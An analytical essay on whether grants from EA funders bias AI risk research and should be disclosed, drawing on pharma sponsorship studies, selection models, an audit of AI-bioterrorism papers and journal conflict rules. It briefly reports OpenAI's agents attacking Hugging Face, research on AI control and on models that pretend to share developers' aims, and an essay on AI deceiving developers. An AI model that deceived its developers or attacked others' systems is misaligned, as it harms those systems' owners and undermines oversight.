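The largest body of evidence on funding and findings comes from medicine. Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021) explains that most reports of clinical trials declare who paid, and that many trials are similar enough to compare. The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The review found 75 papers, covering more than 8,000 trials, that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

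Most of the results are risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means that something happened equally often in both groups of studies, and 1.27 means it happened 27 per cent more often in the company-sponsored ones.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
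| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, the first ratio would imply that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for that ratio as moderate quality and the evidence on studies' conclusions as low quality. The interval for harms is too wide to support a conclusion either way.

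The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or chose which outcomes to report, and the sponsored trials did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). Any bias must have come from something the usual quality checks miss. A company might, for instance, test its drug against too low a dose of a rival or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. The last row of the table is the closest thing here to evidence that sponsored researchers slanted what they said, since they more often drew conclusions that their own results didn't support.

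The review's search ended in 2015, and nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. A company that pays for a large trial only when it expects the drug to work would produce a ratio above 1 without biasing the results. Lundh and colleagues nevertheless concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is a little stronger than such comparisons can support.

A bigger problem with applying these ratios to EA funders is that their financial incentives differ from a drug maker's. A drug maker owns the product under test, profits when doctors prescribe it, and often runs the trial itself. A foundation that pays for research on AI risk has nothing to sell and earns no money from an alarming paper. It might prefer to learn that the danger is small, because it could then spend the money on other causes, such as malaria. However, its staff have built careers and a large programme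 around the danger, so they may be attached to the belief that it is serious even if they don't profit from it.

Medical researchers have also tended to treat charities as neutral funders. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* reports that 40 per cent of the industry-supported analyses recommended the experimental drug without reservation, compared with 22 per cent of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper grouped analyses funded by charities with unfunded ones, so its comparison can't detect whether charities bias research in their own favour.

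The closest parallel for whether funding keeps researchers silent comes from nuclear weapons policy. Egeland and Pelopidas, in *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), interviewed analysts and surveyed the funding of 45 leading think tanks. They found that effectively all of them took money from nuclear contractors or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, and concluded that the money had real effects on intellectual freedom. Think tanks resemble AI policy groups more than drug trials do, but these donors had a much more obvious stake in the findings than a foundation has. The study also had almost no think tanks without such funding for comparison, so its conclusion about silence rests heavily on the interviews.

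### How selection works

A disaster in heart medicine shows how a funder can bias a field's research without influencing anyone in it. In the 1970s cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown of Harvard warned that they could make the condition worse, and his group judged them by whether patients died, which took years to establish. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle were more enthusiastic and measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the enthusiasts and arranged for Morganroth to chair an industry conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding and published a great deal. By the time a large trial showed that the drugs increased deaths, they had killed tens of thousands of people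 or more.

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, compared what Morganroth recommended in 1978 with what he recommended in 1986 and found the same methods. He had not changed his view for the companies, which had picked him because of it. To check that selection alone could mislead a field, Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation in which nobody's beliefs respond to money:

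1. Twenty researchers choose between giving a drug and giving no treatment. No treatment is really better, with a success rate of 50 per cent against the drug's 45.
2. Each researcher has slightly different methods, which make each option look better or worse than it is.
3. In every round, each researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of the option she thinks is better. She then revises her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.
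4. There is a 2 per cent chance each round that someone leaves. A newcomer takes their place and copies the methods of an existing researcher. Someone who runs a tenth of the field's trials has a one in ten chance of being the person copied.
5. A company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose methods make the drug appear to succeed more than 48 per cent of the time.

Even modest funding made the researchers less likely to settle on the right answer, and larger sums reduced their chances further. The extra trials gave the company's favourites more influence over their colleagues and more successors. When all the researchers used the same methods, the company had no basis for choosing among them, so its money made no difference.

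Holman and Bruner then added a public funder that rewarded the most productive researchers. This made the problem worse, because the company's money had helped make those researchers productive. The public funder could reduce the problem by ignoring company-funded trials when judging productivity. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, pointed out that the public funder would first have to know who had company money, and that researchers' disclosures are often poor. They also objected that no real company knows in advance which researchers' methods will suit it. In their own version, the company has to learn this from results, and it still misleads the field.

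An invented example shows the same process with opinions about AI. Ten researchers each publish two papers a year. Five put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent and five put it at 20, so the average is 11 per cent, whether it is taken across researchers or papers. A foundation then funds the five worried researchers, who can then publish six papers a year each. The worried group now produces 30 of the field's 40 papers, and the average estimate per paper rises to 15.5 per cent.

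Later, two people from each group retire, and four students replace them. Since three quarters of the papers come from the worried group, three of the four students train there and adopt its estimate. Six researchers now say 20 per cent and four say 2, for an average of 12.8. If the foundation also funds the new recruits, the average per paper is 16.7. Nobody has changed their mind, but the average estimate in the literature is about 50 per cent higher than at the start.

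All of this could happen whether or not the foundation is right about AI risk. In Holman and Bruner's simulation the company backs the worse treatment, but a funder with better judgement could presumably use the same process to move a field towards the truth. Companies could also push in the opposite direction to the foundation by funding academics who doubt the danger. Researchers in the simulation can test treatments thousands of times, but nobody can run repeated trials of human extinction. Evidence is therefore less likely to correct a bias in research on AI risk, so the choice of whom to fund matters more.

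### The audit of papers on AI and bioterrorism

The most detailed attempt to connect EA funding with the quality of AI risk research came from an anonymous blogger who writes as 1a3orn. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published the policy paper *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. The paper argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, in a form that anyone can download and modify, and cited help with biological weapons as one of the dangers. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn (2023) followed up every citation about biological weapons that the blogger could find in the paper.

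1a3orn looked in the cited works for evidence that a language model gives people information they couldn't easily get from a search engine or a textbook. 1a3orn also looked for evidence that a lack of such information, rather than the difficulty of the laboratory work, stops people from making biological weapons. The table covers three of the cited works and a paper from one of the same groups that appeared while 1a3orn was writing.

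| Work | Evidence offered | 1a3orn's objection | Open Philanthropy money |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* | Students without graduate training in science questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic | No group of students used only a search engine | About $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two authors worked |
| *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse* | An overview with no experiments | Speculative, as the paper itself acknowledges | $77,000 to the author |
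| *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* | A statement issued after a meeting | Mostly cites government documents, and is more concerned with specialised AI than with chatbots | About $500,000 to Helena, the think tank behind it |
| *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* | Participants questioned two versions of an open model about obtaining the 1918 influenza virus | No group used only a search engine | SecureBio, as above |

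The missing comparison is a serious fault. If students with a search engine could have named four dangerous viruses as quickly as students with a chatbot, the experiment hasn't shown that the chatbot adds any danger. Other organisations, including the Center for AI Safety, nevertheless cited the first paper as evidence that it does.

The blogger 1a3orn also listed at least $5 million from Open Philanthropy to the Centre for the Governance of AI and at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety. The listed sums total about $11 million, although 1a3orn wrote of "at least tens of millions". Most of the grants went to whole organisations and did not necessarily pay for these papers.

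The blogger 1a3orn offered two explanations. Open Philanthropy might have wanted to know the answer and funded experiments that, through an oversight, could not provide it. Or it might have wanted, and got, papers to cite in support of a policy it already favoured. 1a3orn said the truth could lie between the two. Selection would also explain the pattern. A funder worried about biological weapons gives money to biologists who share that worry and don't think to include a control group because the danger seems obvious to them.

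Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that several AI researchers had shared the audit. Replies to *Propaganda or Science* on LessWrong were fairly receptive to its criticism of the science. A SecureBio employee, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded them, agreed that none of the papers showed that current models increased the risk, and wanted to see the second experiment repeated with a control group. One of that experiment's authors accepted some of the criticism and conceded that, without a control group, the experiment could not show that current open models made an attack more likely. The author said the team was more worried about future models.

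Others thought 1a3orn had misread the policy paper, which did not recommend banning existing models and explicitly stated in a footnote that it was not claiming they were too risky. 1a3orn conceded that the post should have distinguished more carefully between current and future models, but thought the paper blurred the difference too. The SecureBio employee added that biologists in this field have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn replied that an organisation asking for new laws based on secret evidence must be beyond reproach in its reasoning, its funding and the evidence it does show. That is a high standard, but readers who can't see the secret evidence have little else by which to judge the organisation's claims.

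Two of the replies addressed whether the funder shaped the research. Someone who had worked for a year and a half at an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could recall only one project the funder had requested, and did not think colleagues chose topics to please it. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had funded the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where a researcher had written a paper arguing the opposite, that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. 1a3orn had cited that paper and complained that nobody on LessWrong or the EA Forum seemed to have mentioned it. If so, Open Philanthropy's funding did not prevent an inconvenient paper, but the community around the funder ignored that paper.

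RAND, another Open Philanthropy grantee, was already running a controlled comparison. In January 2024 it reported no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with a language model and plans made with the internet alone. That result counts against the suspicion that the funder's grantees could produce only alarming findings. Models have improved greatly since then, so neither the audit nor RAND's result is good evidence of how dangerous current models are.

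Like the experiments 1a3orn criticised, the audit has no control group. 1a3orn did not examine papers on biological weapons by people without EA money, so nobody can tell whether the funded papers were worse than usual. They may not have been, since 1a3orn also found the material from OpenAI and Anthropic weak, in Anthropic's case because the company published its conclusions but not the data. The audit also started from a single policy paper, chosen partly because AI policy specialists had praised it, and commenters noticed that those specialists were the paper's co-authors.

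### The funder's account

In 2024, Open Philanthropy said that it turned down most of the AI grant opportunities it saw, for many reasons, and that funding someone did not mean it endorsed everything they believed. It said its AI staff spent almost no time advocating particular policies. Most of the money went to training people and to basic research, because the staff were unsure how large the risks were and which mattered most. Open Philanthropy also said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all.

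Some of Open Philanthropy's grantees have publicly disagreed with it. Percy Liang, for example, put his name to the 2024 call for stronger evidence before major policy commitments. Campos and Schiff report that organisations it supports have long argued over whether to pause AI development and whether companies such as Anthropic do more good than harm. Some people in the field have attacked Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI for speeding up the technology they fear. Researchers anxious about offending their funder would be unlikely to criticise that grant.

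But most of these arguments are between people who already agree that the danger is serious and disagree about what to do. Campos and Schiff say the funding let Open Philanthropy express its "strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels", and they report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". The 2024 account did not show whether the hundreds of dissenting grantees were a large or small share of the total.

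Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of the grants, had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Open Philanthropy's staff said that they recommended such projects to other donors, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. If they were right, little worthwhile work went unfunded. A critic in the same discussion disputed this. The critic also guessed that an organisation could lose a grant over public criticism of Good Ventures or Dustin Moskovitz. Even if that guess was wrong, a grantee who believed it would have a reason to keep quiet.

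Open Philanthropy has also paid people to disagree with it. In 2023 it ran an essay competition with $225,000 in prizes for work that might change its staff's minds about when human-level AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. One winning essay argued that an AI system had a less than 1 per cent chance of learning by default to deceive its developers, a central fear in the field. The competition suggests that Open Philanthropy was not looking only for agreement.

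The competition is evidence against the worry that researchers keep quiet when they disagree with their funder, but weaker evidence against the worry that the funder chooses researchers who already agree with it. It showed researchers that they could criticise the funder's views and even earn money by doing so. However, $225,000 is less than a tenth of one per cent of the $330 million that Open Philanthropy had by then committed to AI risk. The regular grants do much more to determine who works in the field, because they can cover several years' salary and a team of students, while a prize is a single payment.

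### Recent research

Studies from 2025 and 2026 address related questions but do not establish whether grants change what researchers say about AI risk. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) applies the idea of industrial selection to technology, but it focuses on money from companies. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and sorted their authors into people who work on AI safety, including extreme risks, and people who work on AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as bias. About 83 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same group, and 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two groups.

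The field may be divided because separate funders were building separate communities, but people with different training and concerns would also tend to work apart. Roytburg and Miller did not record who funded the papers. Someone could add that information from the acknowledgements and check whether researchers with EA money are more isolated than other safety researchers. The result would still be incomplete, because the study left out work that appeared only as preprints, and many AI safety researchers publish on forums and websites without formal peer review.

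Nobody appears to have published a study comparing the stated views of AI researchers before and after they received money from an EA funder.

### How to find out

A study of whether grants change what researchers say about AI risk would start by collecting statements they made well before they first applied for a grant. Statements from the month before would be too late, because an applicant may already be writing with the funder in mind. The investigators would collect each person's statements again two or three years after the funding decision, then give both sets to readers who didn't know who had received money.

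The best comparison group would be applicants whom the funder narrowly rejected. Suppose recipients put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent before the grant and 16 per cent afterwards, while the narrowly rejected applicants went from 10 to 15 per cent. The grant could then account for only about one percentage point of the recipients' six-point increase. The rest would be due to something that affected both groups, such as the release of a much better model.

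The study would have to be fairly large. If individuals' estimates commonly drift by 15 points in either direction over three years, detecting an average effect of 5 points would take nearly 150 people in each group. Many researchers have never published a numerical estimate, so the readers would have to grade the tone of their essays and interviews, which is less precise.

Public statements would not reveal what people had left unsaid, so the investigators could ask recipients anonymously whether they had ever dropped a criticism or a project because of a funder. They could ask the same question of people who had lost their funding or never had any. Selection by funders would be easier to measure because it requires only statements made before the grants. If recipients had already been much more worried about AI risk than rejected applicants of similar ability, the funder had been choosing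 by opinion, whether or not it meant to. This comparison would miss people who never applied because they thought the subject was absurd.

Outsiders can't do most of this alone. Coefficient Giving publishes the grants it makes but not the applications it rejects, so it would have to share those records in confidence with researchers it doesn't fund. It could also draw lots among proposals it rated equally highly, which would create two comparable groups. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto found that random funding counteracted selection in their simulation. A lottery among finalists would counteract it less, because the funder would already have chosen the finalists according to its preferences.

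## Whether a grant from these funders is a competing interest

Journal editors ask authors to report their financial ties without first requiring proof that the money influenced the work, and they leave readers to decide whether the ties matter. Nobody has shown that grants from EA funders change what researchers say about AI risk, but such a grant could still count as a competing interest. For a grant from Coefficient Giving, that depends on how the editors treat charities and on whether the charity or its donors could gain from a warning about AI.

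### The journals' rules

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes the rules that many medical journals follow. Its *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* requires authors to disclose whatever "might bias or be seen to bias their work". The committee treats perceived conflicts as seriously as actual ones. It accepts that a relationship may have had no bad influence on a paper and that people may disagree about which relationships are conflicts, but it regards deliberately omitting one from the disclosure form as misconduct.

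ICMJE's disclosure rules cover charities. On its form, ICMJE tells authors to list their ties to "for-profit or not-for-profit third parties" whose "interests" the manuscript could affect, and to include anything they are unsure about.

Coefficient Giving surely has an interest in whether governments take warnings about AI seriously, even if it never earns money from them. Its chair, Cari Tuna, said in an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that its AI safety work funds tests of what AI systems can do, research on safeguards, think tanks working on policy, journalism about AI and training for people to work in the field. "Interests" could be read narrowly to mean only money, and an author with a Coefficient Giving grant might argue for that reading because a non-profit hospital can profit from a favourable paper and a foundation can't.

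In a debate with Alexander Berger, published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich described large-scale philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence" and argued that it deserves the same scrutiny as any other power. Berger thought Reich was demanding too much public justification, and replied that a foundation acts on a view of what is good, much as a person does when giving away a few hundred dollars. But disclosure is a small demand, and a funder can accept Berger's whole account of philanthropy and still tell readers whom it pays.

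Whether an author has to disclose a grant also depends on when it was received. ICMJE asks authors to disclose support for the work itself with no time limit, and other relationships from the past 36 months. The 36-month period dates from a form that the editors introduced in 2009 with *Uniform format for disclosure of competing interests in ICMJE journals*. The form's financial questions then concerned commercial entities, so an author could have left out a foundation's grant. They also covered the financial ties of an author's spouse and children under 18. A later proposal from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) covers only 24 months but includes every financial interest related to medicine or the life sciences, whether it involves a company or a charity. Authors then mark the interests they think are relevant.

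Under the 36-month rule, someone who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023 would have listed grants held since May 2020. The rule also separates funding for a piece of work from the author's other ties. Signing a statement rarely requires a grant, so for most AI risk statements, signatories would leave the funding line blank and list all the grants that interest Caruso among their other ties.

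*Nature* defines financial competing interests largely by whether an organisation could gain or lose money through the publication, so a grantee could more easily argue that a foundation's grant belongs only in the acknowledgements. It also asks about non-financial interests, such as an unpaid role in an advocacy group. *Science* asks about affiliations, funding sources and financial holdings that might raise questions of bias, and also about beliefs, as Patrick Lin pointed out in the dispute over philosophy journals. A researcher with a current Coefficient Giving grant for AI safety work would probably have to mention it somewhere when submitting an article on AI risk to any of these journals.

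She would not have to mention it to sign an open letter on a website. ICMJE's *Disclosure Forms* explains that authors return the form to the journal considering their manuscript, and an open letter has no such journal. The rules do apply when a journal prints the letter, because ICMJE's requirement covers a manuscript "of any type or format". Even then, they apply only to the authors, not to the thousands of people who may add their names online afterwards.

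### The *Lancet* statement of February 2020

The nearest precedent for a disputed declaration of interests on a group statement is one that *The Lancet* published on 19 February 2020, in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. In it, 27 scientists supported their colleagues in China. They praised the Chinese response, cited papers that traced the virus to wildlife, and wrote that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They invited others to sign online, and about 20,000 people did. The statement ended with the sentence "We declare no competing interests."

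*Under-fire Lancet admits conflict of interest on lab-leak letter* (Times Higher Education, 2021) reported that Peter Daszak, a British zoologist, had organised the statement as well as signing it. He ran the EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit research organisation in New York that had worked for years with the Wuhan Institute of Virology and had passed on American government money to it for research on bat coronaviruses. If the virus had come out of a laboratory, that institute was the obvious suspect, and Daszak's organisation would have faced awkward questions. Readers of the declaration would have assumed that none of the 27 signatories had any connection with the institute.

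Critics later obtained emails under freedom of information law and alleged that some people who helped produce the statement had hidden their role to make it look like the unprompted agreement of independent scientists. Jamie Metzl, a writer who thought a laboratory leak was possible, wrote to the journal's editor, Richard Horton, about Daszak's conflict of interest and got no reply.

In June 2021, sixteen months after publication, the journal's editors conceded in an addendum that there may be "differences in opinion as to what constitutes a competing interest", and they invited the authors to review their declarations. Daszak supplied a much longer one, which described his organisation's research in the region and its work with the Wuhan institute. He also withdrew from the journal's inquiry into the origin of the virus. That December, Horton told a committee of British MPs that Daszak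 "should certainly have declared his competing interests right at the beginning".

Some of the original authors published a second letter in July 2021, again arguing for a natural origin. This time they declared a great deal. One listed her collaborations in at least 40 countries, including with the Wuhan institute, and her spouse's ownership of a construction company. Three signatories of the first letter did not sign the second.

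The omission misled the other signatories as well as the readers. Christian Drosten, a German virologist who signed, said in 2022 that he would have "at least asked questions" if the people involved had told him about the experiments in Wuhan. Three signatories later told the *Wall Street Journal* that a laboratory accident was plausible enough to consider. Arguments for disclosure usually concern the public, but an organiser with an undeclared interest is also asking colleagues to lend their reputations to a statement without knowing about that interest. An AI researcher invited to sign a statement might reasonably want to know first who pays the people who wrote it.

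A full declaration in February 2020 would have given readers less reason to treat the 27 signatures as independent judgements, and journalists might have asked more questions. It would not have changed the evidence on where the virus came from.

The case is relevant to EA grants in one respect, because the tie that *The Lancet* should have published involved a non-profit and public research money, with no shares or product. Anyone who thinks only company money can create a competing interest has to explain why Horton was wrong about Daszak.

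The comparison is also unfair to grantees because Daszak had worked with the institute under suspicion, so a laboratory leak would have damaged him personally. If AI turned out to be harmless, a researcher with a Coefficient Giving grant might lose her next grant, but she would not be blamed for a disaster. A closer match for Daszak would be an AI company employee who organised a letter condemning the idea that the company's systems were dangerous, and who did not disclose the job.

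### A paper in *Science*

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) warns of an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. The final version appeared in May 2024 in *Science*, which asks authors to declare competing interests. The paper resembles an AI risk statement, but it also gives arguments. It begins by citing the Center for AI Safety's statement, which several of the paper's 25 authors had signed.

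The acknowledgements in the authors' own version list many ties. Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind, and Gillian Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy until 2023. Pieter Abbeel had co-founded one AI company and was a partner in an investment firm, Trevor Darrell had co-founded another AI company, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer at Mobileye. Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind after the authors wrote the paper. Four authors held research chairs from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Those chairs are the only charitable or public research support in the list, and no EA funder appears in it.

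At least two of the authors had received such support. The table compares what some of them declared with the EA funding recorded elsewhere, including funding that came later.

| Author | Declared with the paper | Support from an EA funder |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn Song | President of Oasis Labs | Open Philanthropy recommended $330,000 for her research |
| David Krueger | A UK government post in 2023; board of the Center for AI Policy from 2024 | Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 over four years |
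| Ashwin Acharya | Adviser to the Civic AI Security Program; formerly at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Indirect, through that institute and through RAND, his employer |
| Yoshua Bengio | CIFAR chair | Later: Coefficient Giving backs LawZero, his research organisation |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Nothing | Later: a gift from Good Ventures for his public work on AI safety |

Krueger's grant is the clearest omission. Open Philanthropy dates its support for him to April 2021, so a four-year grant starting then would still have been running when the paper came out. The grant paid for his work on AI safety, and the paper calls on companies and public funders to spend much more on such work. Under ICMJE's wording, he would have had to list it. It is less certain that *Science* would also have required this, and an author could fairly say that the grant supported his laboratory and had nothing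 to do with this paper.

The acknowledgements also omit company ties. Hinton had worked at Google until May 2023, well within 36 months, but his job there isn't listed. Newspapers had covered his departure so widely that the omission could have misled hardly any readers at the time, but someone reading the paper in 2040 may not know he worked there.

Bengio and colleagues also had an interest that no disclosure form would have covered. They asked companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Many of the authors do that kind of research, so they and their students would be among the most likely recipients. Physicists who ask for a new particle accelerator have the same kind of interest, but nobody expects them to declare it, because a tie is worth declaring mainly when readers can't see it, and this one is plain from the request.

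Still, the journal's form did some good. Song declared her company, Oasis Labs, in this paper by May 2024. Four months later, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* appeared on a website and listed only her Berkeley affiliation. The difference suggests that organisers could get fuller answers just by asking.

The support for Bengio and Hinton came after the paper, so neither could have declared it then. Fortune reported in January 2026 that LawZero's backers include Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute and the Gates Foundation. Yuval Noah Harari, who also co-wrote the paper, sits on LawZero's board. According to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?*, the gift from Good Ventures lets Hinton choose the events and conversations where he can do the most for AI safety.

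Hinton's gift is unusual because it pays for the warnings themselves. It is no evidence that Good Ventures changed his mind, since he had left Google and started warning people years earlier. But if he signs another statement, the gift should clearly be listed beside his name. These two cases also show a weakness in any look-back period. A scientist who becomes famous for worrying about AI may attract funders who share the worry, and a form that covers only the past three years will miss money that arrives the year after she signs. She may have hoped for that money when she signed, or never thought of it. An organiser that keeps its statement open for new names could at least ask earlier signatories to update their disclosures once a year.

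### Shares in Anthropic

The funder has an interest in its mission, and some of the people behind its grants also have, or have had, a financial interest in AI, mainly through Anthropic.

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested in it. Anthropic's value has risen so much since then that even a small early stake could now be worth a great deal. Moskovitz has reportedly moved his shares into a non-profit vehicle. If so, he can't spend the gains on himself, but a rise in the share price would still leave more money for the causes he supports, perhaps including signatories' grants. A rise would make Tallinn personally richer unless he has made a similar arrangement.

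Holden Karnofsky's position is better documented, because he has written that he has "a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI via my spouse". His wife, Daniela Amodei, is the president and a co-founder of Anthropic and earlier worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky helped to found Open Philanthropy and was one of its two chief executives in late 2022, when it gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million, and, as The Logic noted, Karnofsky once sat on OpenAI's board.

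In 2023, when Karnofsky was preparing to leave grantmaking to work on AI safety standards, readers pressed him on his conflict of interest. One pointed out that Open Philanthropy had generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees in 2017, when he was in charge. Karnofsky answered that his wife had pledged to donate 80 per cent of her Anthropic shares, though the pledge was not legally binding, and that she had not pledged any of her OpenAI shares. He said he often opened meetings by mentioning the conflict, in case the other person hadn't heard about it.

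In a later exchange he explained why she did not plan to sell all her shares. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried voting rights that mattered for how Anthropic was run, and that he could hardly claim to be impartial about his wife's company even if she held no shares. He added that his new role gave him no authority over grants, and that he believed nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares, if it affected them at all. "I have a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away," he wrote. He later went to work for Anthropic.

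This is a fuller account than almost any signatory has given, and it includes the parts that don't flatter him. But it relies on his own assessment of which way his interest would bias him. The 80 per cent pledge is also less reassuring than it looks. If the shares were worth $1 billion (an invented figure), the family would keep $200 million, which is enough to affect anyone's judgement, and the other $800 million would still go to causes they had chosen.

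A researcher who got a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2022 had an interest in keeping her grant, but the grant gave her no stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's share price could have affected her signature only if the shares influenced Karnofsky or Moskovitz, one of them influenced the choice of grants, and she either sensed what they wanted or was chosen because she already agreed. Each step could happen. But if each had a 30 per cent chance of having mattered in a particular case, given that the earlier ones had, the chance of all three would be less than 3 per cent. The shares are therefore a good reason for the funder to disclose its donors' investments, but a rather poor reason to treat each grantee as if she held the shares herself.

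### Money from the AI companies' staff

Coefficient Giving may become much more directly connected to AI wealth. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, published an essay predicting a very large increase in American philanthropy. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, she estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together held about $370 billion that could go to charity. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion, which Berger rounds to about $40 billion and compares to four or five Gates Foundations.

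The estimate therefore covers wealth from both companies and assumes that both sell shares to the public, which they were still planning to do in early September 2026. Berger warned in the debate with Reich that the value of two volatile companies could change a great deal, and that nobody had seen a surge of giving like this before. Reich thought the estimate might be far too high, because rich people have tended to give away only 1 to 1.5 per cent of their wealth a year. He also worried about donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to a working charity. But he said that people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years may want to spend quickly.

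The rate of giving makes an enormous difference.

| Share of the $370 billion given away each year | Amount |
|---|---|
| 1.5 per cent, the top of Reich's range for the wealthy | $5.6 billion |
| 5 per cent, the usual minimum for a private foundation | $18.5 billion |
| 10 per cent, Ransohoff's assumption | $37 billion |

Only part of this would go through Coefficient Giving. About half of the assets belong to the OpenAI Foundation, which makes its own decisions, and Berger told the audience to expect "well under 50 percent" deference to organisations like his. If Anthropic's donors gave away $18.5 billion a year, their half of Ransohoff's total, and a tenth went through Coefficient Giving, that would be $1.85 billion a year. Coefficient Giving expects to give $2 billion in 2026, but TNW reports that about half is a one-off increase for global health charities. Without that increase its budget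 would be about $1 billion, which a tenth of the Anthropic money could nearly triple.

Coefficient Giving is less dependent than that today. Tuna told Stanford PACS that over $200 million of what it directed in 2025 came from donors other than her and Moskovitz. When Smith put the rumour to him, Berger answered, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said his organisation lacked the personal stakes that others had in the rivalry between the two companies. It also exchanged notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which had hired one of his colleagues. The denial is credible about where the money has come from, but it doesn't address where the money may come from next. An organisation that hopes for large gifts from Anthropic's staff already has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

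The grant to Redwood Research is a useful test because Redwood has done work for which its independence mattered. Coefficient Giving records the grant as $36,566,000, for research on how to control AI systems and on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the attack with two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The attack seriously embarrassed OpenAI, and Redwood's main backer hopes for donations from OpenAI's biggest rival.

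A suspicious reader could object to that, but the obvious alternatives were worse. An investigator paid by OpenAI would have had a reason to go easy on it, and Berger told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff. OpenAI also chose Redwood itself, about a year after its lawyers had demanded to know whether its critics' funders held shares in competitors, so it evidently decided that the grant did not disqualify Redwood. Readers of the investigation should know about the grant, and could reasonably conclude that it made Redwood more independent of OpenAI.

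TNW raises a different concern, that if the share prices of AI companies fell, the money for examining those companies would fall too, possibly when the public needed it most. This is more a risk to the field's budget than a competing interest, but it could become one if organisations funded by AI wealth saw a crash in AI shares as a threat to their survival and softened a report that might help cause a crash.

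### Which way a warning moves the price

Whether donors with Anthropic shares gain from warnings about AI depends on how governments and customers respond. Critics usually assume that the donors gain. If a government responds by licensing developers, a rule that costs $50 million a year to follow would be a minor expense for Anthropic but may put a start-up out of business, leaving the large companies with fewer rivals. Anthropic also markets itself as the careful company, so customers who worry about AI may prefer it. Warnings that AI is immensely powerful also make Anthropic's product sound more impressive.

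There is at least as strong a case that regulation would hurt Anthropic's investors. They value the company on the assumption that its revenue will keep growing, which requires better models every few months, and a pause or a long approval process would delay those models. *Managing extreme AI risks* proposes rules that would fall most heavily on companies like Anthropic. It reserves the strictest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems, would require their developers to prove that the risks are acceptable, and would spare small models and academic research. That does not look like a plan to protect incumbents from start-ups, though a start-up trying to build a frontier model would have to meet the same standard.

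Whether a grant is a competing interest also depends on what the statement proposes. The six-month pause proposed in March 2023 would have held back OpenAI, which had built GPT-4, while companies behind it caught up, so an investor in Anthropic might have welcomed it. If governments adopted the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, investors would lose much of what they are paying for. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 recommends no policy, so nobody could have confidently predicted its effect on a share price.

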